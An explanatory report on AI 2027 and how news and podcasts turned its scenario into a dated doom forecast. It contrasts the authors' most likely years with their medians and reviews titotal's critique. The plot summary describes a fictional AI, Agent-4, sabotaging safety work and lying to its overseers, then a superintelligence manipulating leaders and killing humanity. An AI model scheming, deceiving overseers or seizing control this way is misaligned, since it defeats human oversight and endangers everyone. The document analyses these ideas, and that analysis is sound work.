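# How news coverage and YouTube videos retold the AI 2027 scenario as a prediction

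## What AI 2027 is, and what a scenario, a most likely year and a median mean

AI 2027 is a detailed story about how artificial intelligence could develop between mid-2025 and 2030, with a month-by-month account of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and far surpass human abilities by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, they wipe out humanity in 2030. Many people know the story only through newspapers, YouTube videos and Chinese-language summaries, many of which presented it as a prediction that doom would arrive on a particular date. Whether that was fair depends on what the authors wrote and on a few easily confused ideas about probability.

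AI 2027 has five named authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who in 2021 wrote a similar story about the years up to 2026, which his co-authors think aged remarkably well. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student specializing in AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these four wrote the content and the fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote it to be more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes no credit for the forecast itself.

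Work on AI 2027 began more than a year before publication. In *50*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled writing a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote one period, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the result away and started again, several times.

### The plot and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever firm leads the field. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster with AI help than without. In January 2027, a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. China steals a copy of it in February.

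In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Agent-3 automates coding but not yet research. Someone still has to choose which experiments to run, and experiments use scarce computing power, so progress is only four times as fast as it would be with humans alone. By June it is ten times as fast. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. The next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain uses it to make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

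Agent-4 is also "misaligned", meaning that its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to train into it. The company's safety researchers collect signs that it is sabotaging their work, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the model, with China two months behind.

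The story splits here. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. By December 2027 Agent-5 is a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. For the next two and a half years, the AI makes itself useful to politicians and generals, the economy booms, robots build factories that build more robots, and most people conclude that the worriers were wrong. In mid-2030, when the AI no longer needs people and finds them in the way, it kills them with biological weapons.

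In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and builds a weaker model whose reasoning humans can read. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but it does what its overseers want. Humans survive, and a small group of executives and officials keeps control.

| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
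|---|---|---|
| Coding automated (superhuman coder) | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Committee vote | October 2027, 6–4 to continue | October 2027, 6–4 to slow down |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| US–China treaty | 2029, a sham agreed between two misaligned AIs | July 2028 |
| Human extinction | mid-2030 | does not happen |

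The year in the title is when AI research is automated and, in one ending, when superintelligence arrives, but not when anyone dies. Even people who worked on the scenario can confuse its dates. Lifland, summarizing the race ending from memory for AXRP, put its US–China deal in 2028, which is the date from the other ending. In his launch post, Alexander wrote that superintelligence arrives "by early 2028" and that, if AI is misaligned, it could move against humans as early as 2030.

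Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control instead. Lifland told AXRP that they added this second ending partly to see what success would look like. They tried for a while to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable. Lifland said they also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. A retelling that drops the slowdown ending therefore keeps the branch they found more plausible but omits the one they included partly to avoid seeming overconfident.

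### Scenario and forecast

A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go. It can be worth telling even if that exact course is unlikely, just as an army can learn from simulating an invasion that will probably never come. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is by a given date. "A 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027" is a forecast, and "probably not before 2035" is a vaguer one.

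AI 2027 is a scenario with forecasts attached. In supplements on the website, the team estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive and how quickly superintelligence would follow, expressing these estimates as probabilities spread over many years. The story follows one path among those possibilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues used both "scenario" and "forecast" when they described the site as a "research-backed AI scenario forecast". A journalist can therefore correctly call AI 2027 a forecast, but it would be a mistake to report a date from the story with more confidence than the team's probabilities support.

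### The most likely year and the median

The mode and the median are two ways to summarize a forecast of when something will happen. The AI Futures Project defined both in a January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The mode, or modal year, is the year in which they think a milestone is most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving.

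A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart. An example with invented figures, a forecast for some AI milestone made at the start of 2026, can illustrate this.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 17% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% |
| Later or never | 34% | – |

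No year has a higher chance than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. The running total is 45% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029 (around the end of May, if the chance is spread evenly over the year), so the median is in 2029. The milestone has only a one-in-five chance of arriving in 2027, even though that is the most likely year.

The median can be later than the most likely year because of the shape of the forecast. A milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive earlier than today, but it can arrive decades late or not at all. Those possibilities pull the median later without changing the most likely year. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, pointed to two public forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, whose aggregate forecasts for AGI peaked in 2027 or at its very end but had medians in 2031. In November 2025,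 the AI Futures Project added a note to the web version of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been its team's most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

The mode and the median both summarise the same forecast, and neither is the "real" prediction. The mode is a reasonable choice for someone who has to set a story in a particular year, though it depends on how the forecast divides up time, because in the invented forecast "later or never" has a bigger share than any single year. The median is better for comparing forecasters, or one forecaster at two dates, because it uses the whole spread. Comparing a mode with a median is seriously misleading. Someone who reported the invented forecast's mode one spring and its median the next would announce a two-year delay, even though the forecaster had changed nothing.

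### What detail does to probability

Each detail in a story is one more thing that has to come true. Suppose a story has four details, each with a 70% chance of coming true, and that they are independent, so one coming true doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that the first two both come true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Adding the third detail lowers it to about 34%, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 24%. So the whole story will probably not happen, even though each detail is more likely than not. If the story must also take place in 2027, and we give that year the 20% chance from the invented forecast and treat it as independent of the details, the figure falls to about 5%.

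Treating the events in AI 2027 as independent understates their combined probability, at least for the scenario's central claim. Lifland told AXRP that, in the team's view, the time until coding is automated and the time from there to superintelligence are closely linked, because both depend on how much capability a given amount of computing power and research produces. If coding is automated early, that is evidence that AI needs less of both than expected, and the next step should be quick as well. If two events each have a 70% chance, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 63%, rather than the 49% it would be if they were independent.

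Still, a story can't be likelier than its least likely part, and some parts of AI 2027 are unlikely. Its authors had to decide what Agent-4 wants, and they chose an AI that has come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power. Lifland recalls that the team gave that outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Any other specific goal would also have been unlikely, because nobody knows how to predict an AI's goals. So the authors could not have given the full story, including those goals, more than about a 20% chance, whatever they thought about its dates.

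Lifland describes this as a trade-off the writers accepted knowingly. A vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives readers something to disagree with and forces the writers to work out how events would fit together. They aimed to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, which for Lifland were the timing, whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in smaller details, knowing that each was unlikely to be right.

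They also couldn't choose the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary will happen. But if the authors made that guess for 24 months in a row, their story would describe two years without a shock, when the chance of at least one is about 52%. A realistic story needs some surprises, and any surprise the authors name will almost certainly be the wrong one. Lifland thinks they probably included too few, though he concedes that each extra one would have given critics something to mock.

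This is a good defence of the scenario as a piece of work, but it also makes the scenario hard to retell. The vivid, datable events that journalists and video makers will naturally pick out (the stolen model, the 6–4 vote, the biological weapons of mid-2030) are mostly the ones the authors were least confident about. On their *About Us* page, they give April 2027 as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", which is three years before anyone dies in the scenario.

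### Five questions for a retelling

In this report, a retelling is any article, video, interview or summary that describes the scenario to people who may not read the original. It has to leave out almost everything, so omission alone is not a fault. Readers can use five questions to tell whether a retelling has turned the story into a forecast with specific dates.

1. Which event gets which date? Automated coding, superintelligence and extinction have three different dates in the race ending. "AI will destroy us in 2027" moves the last of them forward by about three years.
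2. How likely is it said to be? "Could", "will" and "most likely in" are three different claims, and a date with no probability beside it tends to sound like "will".
3. Do both endings appear? With only the race ending, extinction looks like the authors' single conclusion, when it follows from one side of a close vote.
4. Whose forecast is it? The timing began as Kokotajlo's, and the authors' medians differed by years. A phrase such as "experts predict" can hide one person's view, or turn a disagreement into a consensus.
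5. Was it current when published? The authors kept revising their forecasts after April 2025, so a sentence that was accurate in the first week could be out of date by the end of the year.

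## How the authors presented the date in 2025

The authors were the first to describe AI 2027 to the public, in a foreword, a launch post, several research supplements and a round of interviews. They offered it as one plausible path among many, but they also called it their best guess and put a year in the title, so they were partly responsible for the dated forecasts that followed. Most of what they wrote about when they actually expected AGI went into a footnote, a supplement and a blog post.

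### The foreword

The foreword on the website has changed since launch, but *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a blog post from 3 May, preserves the text as it stood a month after publication. That text already contained both the cautious and the predictive wording.

Kokotajlo and colleagues open with "We predict", followed by the claim that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade. This prediction doesn't give a year for its arrival. They call the scenario "our best guess" about what that impact might look like. A few lines later they explain that they tried to be concrete "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures", and soon after that they write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

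These phrases are compatible, because a path can be one of many and still be likelier than any other the authors could describe. Kokotajlo said roughly this on the podcast of Lawfare, a site about law and national security. He described AI 2027 as one of many possible futures and the one that seemed most likely to the team, and said the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. However, the main text of the foreword did not include a probability or the authors' own estimates of when AGI would arrive. Someone who read the title, the words "best guess" and a story with dated chapters could reasonably conclude that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

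In the first footnote of AI 2027, attached to the "best guess" sentence, the authors clarified that their medians for AGI were somewhat later than 2027. This information was on the front page from the start, but readers had to open the footnote to see it.

The humblest passage in the foreword is in a box headed "Why is it valuable?", where the authors wrote that they had set themselves "an impossible task" and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They were warning how hard it is to know what would happen once superhuman AI existed, and they took its arrival in 2027 as given. In the same box they wrote that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" would let people check years later who had been right. The notes to the story do contain many checkable numbers. For example, the authors forecast that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test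 of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in software.

AI 2027's two endings convey uncertainty about whether humanity survives, but hardly any about when superintelligence arrives, because they reach it within four months of each other. The authors added the second ending partly to avoid looking overconfident, and Lifland told AXRP that all of them would agree that even in that ending the humans could not be very confident of success.

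The authors looked to other people for stories with other dates. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, named three existing ones that would have qualified, and invited anyone who disagreed with a forecast to bet against it. This is good evidence that the authors did not regard their own path as settled. Lifland told AXRP, however, that the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped. The project was also running a role-playing exercise whose players included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, when a company has just built a superhuman coder.

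People who downloaded the PDF got a different preface. In a copy from July 2025, the authors wrote that "much of this is guesswork" and that it was "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. That claim is weaker than the title suggests and closer to what the team believed. But this preface doesn't mention medians, and the PDF's first numbered note is about AI assistants making purchases. The authors also cited their "excellent track record in forecasting", which is relevant only if the story is read as a forecast.

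### Why the story stayed in 2027

Alexander was much more direct in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He began by summarizing the plot as things "we think" will happen, including an intelligence explosion in 2027. (In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further.) Then he asked whether the team really thought events would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no".

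Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 between the previous summer and the launch. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He said the story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that year the most likely and because the date "would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw about a 20% chance of things going at least this fast.

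This was the most useful sentence about the date that anyone on the team published at launch, but it was on Alexander's blog rather than the scenario's website. A journalist who read only the website would have had to work out the same information from the supplements.

Lifland later explained to AXRP in more detail why changing the dates would have been so much trouble. The team could adjust the figures for computing power late in the process without changing much else. Moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff (the period between automated coding and superintelligence) twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. This makes sense, since the authors had written each period as a continuation of the one before. Kokotajlo has said that the team had a draft by December 2024 and spent the following months revising it in response to feedback.

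The choice of 2027 dates from early 2024, when it was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had hardly begun to train them for those. He thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) on which AIs would reach the top score later than 2027 if the trend continued. Lifland was more sceptical. His median was in the mid-2030s a year before publication and about 2031 by the launch.

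The team settled the story's dates before doing most of its work on the timelines supplement, rather than deriving the dates from a model. Lifland said that the takeoff research influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning. He has also said that the timelines model was a significant part of the reason Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median to 2028. The authors presented this research as support for the scenario, but it had helped persuade Kokotajlo that the scenario was probably too fast.

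### What the April 2025 supplement gave

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. To meet their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must do coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. Jurkovic is not one of AI 2027's five authors. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates.

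The forecasters used two models, then made an overall judgement that also considered factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The table shows their medians as of April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets. Each forecaster thought there was a 10% chance of a date before the interval and a 10% chance of a date after it.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
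| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Three of the five model results had medians of 2027, but every forecaster's overall median, which took other factors into account, was in a later year. The table has no column for Kokotajlo, although the story's timing was originally his.

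The forecasters' medians ranged from 2028 to 2033, but they described 2027 as one of the most likely years in every model, including FutureSearch's. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the supplement without the later edits, contains the same claim, so it was in the original. The claim is a fair description of forecasts with a long tail of late dates, and it explains how the group could stand behind a story set in 2027. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz praised the other forecasts as excellent work, then explained why FutureSearch disagreed and put its median at 2033.

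Much of that difference shows up in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. It starts with the date when AIs would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research engineering tasks. The forecasters then added time for each demand of real work that the test leaves out. For learning to work without outside feedback, Jurkovic added 3 months, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch about 18. For handling large and complicated codebases, Jurkovic and Lifland each added 3 months and FutureSearch 11. The forecasters had little data on most of these gaps, so they relied on judgement.

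The time-horizon model is simpler. It extends a trend from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR times skilled humans on a range of tasks, then finds how long a task can be before an AI fails too often. In early 2025 a leading model could do, with 80% reliability, tasks that take skilled humans about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this "time horizon" was doubling every four and a half months.

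Jurkovic and Lifland then had to guess how long the time horizon must be for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of human work, while Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. They also had to guess how likely growth was to be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland put the chance at 45% and Jurkovic at 40%.

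A rough calculation shows how much depends on those two guesses. It uses the central figures, starts in March 2025 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. It leaves out the model's allowances for cost, unreleased AIs and AI's help with research.

| Time horizon needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
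| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The plain trend does not reach a superhuman coder in 2027 with either threshold. It would do so only if the doublings sped up, AI contributed a lot to its own development, or both. The forecasters allowed for AI's contribution, but in December 2025 they disclosed that a bug had exaggerated it. In one example, they meant AI to make progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but their code used 3.06. They estimated that the bug shifted their model's median by about nine months.

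### A reader who saw the gap

Careful readers could immediately see the difference between the story and the forecasts. One researcher, who did not claim to speak for the institute, wrote the MIRI commentary that cited the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts, and titled one section "Mode ≠ Median". As far as the researcher knew, nobody involved in AI 2027 expected events to move as fast as they do in the story. The authors had picked a plausible next event at each step, which leaves out the wars, tariffs, scandals and laws that interrupt real projects. Such shocks can speed AI up, but they can slow it down by much more.

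The researcher also predicted that people would look back on the scenario and decide it had been too fast, because most people don't know how to read this kind of prediction. The researcher wished the authors had warned of this somewhere more visible than footnote 1.

Yet the same commentary opens by complaining that other people were burying the main point, which the researcher described as a strong chance that all humans will be effectively dead in six years. So even someone who understood modes and medians reduced AI 2027 to a dated forecast of doom. Some of the authors would have made a weaker claim. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

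### titotal's critique and the reply

On 19 June 2025, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the most detailed attack on the research behind the date. By then, the authors had reported almost a million visitors to the scenario's website within a few weeks, and a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views.

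titotal did not accuse the authors of claiming that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The critique acknowledges that 2027 was nobody's median and that the authors were arguing only that it was a plausible year. titotal's complaint was that the supplements made the year look better supported than it was. On this view, AI 2027 may have gone viral because it combined a compelling story with research that seemed rigorous.

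Much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings there are:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and the formula produces meaningless numbers after that. With these settings, the curve reaches any threshold for a superhuman coder by about the start of 2029, even if today's AIs could manage only a nanosecond of work and the threshold were a trillion years. titotal accepted that a curve that fails in the long run can still be a decent approximation for a few years, but it then needs some evidence in its favour. The authors had simply set the 10% figure, without any range of uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

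A Reddit user had run a similar test on the authors' simulation, changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which ought to push a superhuman coder into the far future. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. This is probably because nearly half of the simulated futures used the superexponential curve, and most of those reach a superhuman coder within a few years wherever they start. The result is a problem for AI 2027 because the authors justified the story's date by pointing to the most likely year, which, in this model at least, barely depended on how capable AIs actually were.

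The authors did have arguments for some acceleration. Lifland's main one is that AIs will eventually be better than humans at tasks of every length. An AI like that has an infinite time horizon, and a trend with a fixed doubling time never reaches infinity, so the trend must bend upward at some point. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AIs that learn from examples, since there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. Another of the authors' arguments, about the shrinking delay between building a model and releasing it, turned out to count against acceleration, and Lifland agreed to remove it. His main argument is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but it can't establish whether the bend comes in 2026 or 2040, and the forecast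 date depends on that.

Lifland replied to the critique on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected the critique's conclusion. Lifland had already revised the model. Its medians were now 2029 and 2030, but it still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Even if someone was very confident that the doublings would not speed up by themselves, the rest of the model would give them a chance of more than 10%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that publishing the least bad model available was better than publishing none, because other people could then see their reasoning and improve on it.

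The authors made their clearest concession about a graph they had posted on social media, which showed AI time horizons rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They agreed that the curve did not closely resemble a typical run of their model, even among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives that month. They apologized and promised to fix it. The graph matters more than most of the technical points because it is easy to share, and few people will read a supplement full of probability ranges. By showing a single smooth line that ended on the story's own date, the authors themselves had presented a wide forecast as a specific date.

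In the discussion that followed, another reader complained that the marketing had been misleading. Lifland thought the website had been careful, since the authors had called the scenario a best guess and never claimed that it followed from simple extrapolation. He was less happy with the supplement, where they had not said prominently how much the forecast depended on intuitive choices. He had doubts about adding a disclaimer, because people outside the field might then dismiss the forecast as useless. The authors added one in December 2025, writing that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

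*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique, but objected to the word "bad" in its title and found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that he had accepted some of the technical criticisms but almost none of the argument that such forecasts aren't worth making. His position seems reasonable. The critique removes most of the extra confidence a reader might have drawn from seeing that the forecast used a model, but it doesn't make a superhuman coder in 2027 implausible.

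### The November note and the defence of the title

On 22 November 2025 the authors added the caveat from the footnote to the foreword. In a new paragraph, meant "to prevent misunderstandings", they wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. The copy from May 2025 does not have this paragraph. The paragraph now links to forecasts from January 2026, so the authors have edited it since.

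The website now includes an explanation that readers did not have for the first seven and a half months. This should count in favour of journalists and video makers who covered the scenario in that period, because they could find the medians only by looking for them.

Kokotajlo has publicly defended how the authors presented the date. He points out that the footnote was on the front page and that he mentioned his slightly longer timelines in interviews, including the first one, with Kevin Roose of the New York Times. This is a good answer to the charge that the authors hid their real views, but a weaker one to people who objected to the title, since a title reaches many more people than a footnote does.

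One critic on the forum LessWrong said the authors were posing as prophets for short-term attention and would lose their credibility once 2027 came. A member of the team answered that the team had not been set on the title, that it hadn't been his own first choice, and that they would probably have changed it if the critic had objected before the launch. Another reader thought the title hardly mattered. This reader argued that nobody would hold the year against the authors if AI was plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped them if it wasn't.

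That may be right about the authors' reputation, but the title also affected what people took from the scenario in the meantime. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that many people had focused on the timing, more so than the team expected, and that the name was one reason. He was partly pleased, because many people came away thinking that AGI could arrive soon, which the authors wanted to convey. But others fixed on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median.

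## The New York Times coverage of April and May 2025

In the six weeks after the launch, the New York Times published an article about AI 2027 by its technology columnist Kevin Roose, an episode of the podcast Roose co-hosts, and an interview by opinion columnist Ross Douthat. Kokotajlo was the main source for all three. He worded his expectations quite differently in each, and people who saw only a headline missed most of his caution.

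### Roose's article

Roose visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their office in Berkeley about a week before the launch. Other newspapers reprinted his article under different headlines. In Malaysia it ran on 4 April as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025), which mentions no year or catastrophe. In India, the Financial Express ran it a day later as *A Leading AI Lab Predicts the Forthcoming Gloom* (Roose, 2025). That headline misdescribed a small forecasting nonprofit as a leading AI lab, which made the forecast seem to come from a company building the technology.

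The article opens in the present tense with "The year is 2027", then describes Chinese spies and AI models that deceive their engineers. Roose then explains that a nonprofit imagined these events. He calls the result "a piece of rigorously researched science fiction" that uses the authors' best guesses as plot points, which is a fair description. He also writes that the authors expect AI to surpass human-level intelligence in the next two to three years. This was roughly true of Kokotajlo but not of Lifland, whose median for AGI was about 2031.

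Kokotajlo gave the firmest date in the article when he told Roose, "We predict" that AIs will be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His only hedge was "or so", and he gave no probability. The Star also printed the sentence under its photograph of the two men, where people who skimmed the article would see it.

Kokotajlo was slightly more careful when he wrote out four milestones on his whiteboard for Roose. He said that AI would be a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold", and a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of the year. In late 2027 or early 2028 it would become a superintelligent AI researcher, able to build smarter versions of itself, and full superintelligence would follow soon after. On this timeline, superintelligence could easily not arrive until 2028. Kokotajlo has since said that he mentioned his longer timelines to Roose, but the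 article doesn't give a median for anyone.

Roose did not give a date for human extinction. He left out both of the scenario's endings, writing that it ends in late 2027 with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue. When he asked Kokotajlo what life would be like in 2030, Kokotajlo said that if things went well, most people might live much as before, near special zones full of robot factories. If things went badly, he said, "the people would be dead?" Roose also reported that a year earlier, Kokotajlo had told him there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. That estimate had no date attached, but readers of an article about 2027 could easily connect it to that year.

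The article quotes only one sceptic, Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. He said the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was actually developing. Roose himself expected powerful AI soon, but he was not convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills that general intelligence needs, and he distrusted predictions of smooth exponential progress without bottlenecks. He also worried that a dramatic story could draw attention away from duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well, though he still thought the exercise was worthwhile.

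### What Kokotajlo said when interviewers asked about uncertainty

A week later Kokotajlo appeared on Hard Fork, the Times podcast that Roose hosts with the journalist Casey Newton. In *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (Roose and Newton, 2025), the hosts asked him to sketch what was "very likely" to happen in the next couple of years. He answered, "Well, I wouldn't say very likely." He put the chance of autonomous superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 50%.

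A superhuman coder is the first of the four milestones and superintelligence is the last, so the chance Kokotajlo gave superintelligence of arriving by the end of 2027 must have been below 50%. He had told Roose "we predict" about an event that he thought would probably not happen by then. The phrase "or so" brings the quotation closer to his forecast, since his median was only slightly later, but few readers would have taken the quotation to mean a less-than-even chance.

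The hosts also gave critics more attention than the article had. Roose read out an email from David Autor, an economist at MIT, who thought that today's language models lack important parts of human cognition and that making them more powerful would not supply them. As Autor put it, swimming faster and faster doesn't allow you to fly. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that in the story the superhuman coder is not yet AGI and AI research goes through several more paradigm shifts during 2027. They disagreed mainly about how quickly automated coders could help find what was missing. Kokotajlo acknowledged that this stage could take five years instead of one, or only two months.

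Another researcher had told Roose that he took the scenario for an April Fool's joke. Kokotajlo replied that any story in which superintelligence arrives this decade will sound outlandish, and that sceptics should write their own. This is a good answer to people who find the scenario strange, but it does little to persuade those who doubt that superintelligence will arrive this decade. Kokotajlo acknowledged that progress might stall, but he thought superintelligence by the end of the decade was more likely.

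Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the fullest account of their uncertainty on Lawfare's podcast of 15 April, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). In its summary, Lawfare described the subject as the "hypothetical evolution of AI over the coming years". The host, the law scholar Kevin Frazier, called AI 2027 a "hypothetical narrative" and later asked Kokotajlo how uncertain he was. Kokotajlo said that a superhuman coder could arrive as early as 2027 but might take until 2029, 2030 or 2031, and he put the chance of one by early 2028 at 50%. Lifland said a transformation might come in three years, five years, or perhaps ten or twenty.

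Even here, some of the uncertainty was lost. The same summary says the authors concluded that superhuman AI "will develop within the next decade", although Lifland's 80% interval for a superhuman coder ran past 2050. Kokotajlo told Frazier that Lifland's 50% mark was "not that different" from his own, although the supplement put Lifland's at 2030. When Frazier read out Farhadi's criticism, Kokotajlo mostly answered by asking whether anyone could point to something better. He had given a more useful reply earlier in the conversation, citing METR's tests of AIs on engineering tasks that take people up to eight hours. He said that AIs were on course to master such tests in a year or two, but that the first system to do so would probably still not be a superhuman coder.

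### Douthat's interview

The Times published Douthat's interview on 15 May as a podcast episode, *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), and as an edited transcript headlined "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", with the subheading "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario".

The headline's word "forecast" is fair, since Kokotajlo used it himself in the interview and on Lawfare in August 2026. But the headline was wrong to put "Total A.I. Domination" in 2027, and it did so without a "could" or "may". In the scenario, the AI openly turns on people only in mid-2030, and only in the race ending.

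In the printed version of his introduction, Douthat tells readers that "by 2027" some kind of machine god "may be with us", bringing either a strange utopia or a threat to kill everyone. In the audio version, he describes the same two outcomes but places them "within just a few short years", without naming 2027. He adds, only in this version, that he is sceptical that the danger is quite so immediate and dire.

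When Douthat turned to the first stage of the forecast in their Times interview, Kokotajlo added a disclaimer about the date before Douthat asked about it. He said that the scenario was one best guess, that events could go faster or slower, and that he now thought "it would probably be more like 2028". His median had already moved to 2028 before the launch. About eight months after the interview, newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped.

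Douthat replied that this was "an extra year of human civilization, which is very exciting", without asking which milestone Kokotajlo meant or how confident he was. In his joke, the date also marked the end of civilization rather than the arrival of advanced AI. Kokotajlo answered "That's right" and resumed the story with its original dates, with coding automated in early 2027 and the fork in the third quarter of that year. They described both endings but didn't say that the killing happens in 2030. Someone who knew the scenario only from this conversation might well have placed the killing in 2028.

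Douthat pressed Kokotajlo on how fast superintelligence could change the physical world. He had just watched a video of robots struggling to stock a refrigerator, and he noted that factories need land and supply chains, which people control. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to go from the best design for a robot plumber to having many factories produce it. Kokotajlo expected it to go much faster. He said that the United States converted car factories to make bombers in a couple of years during the Second World War, so superintelligences might convert them to make robots in about six months, especially if governments cut regulations to stay ahead of China. He also argued that a slower transformation would not help much if the AIs were deceiving everyone throughout.

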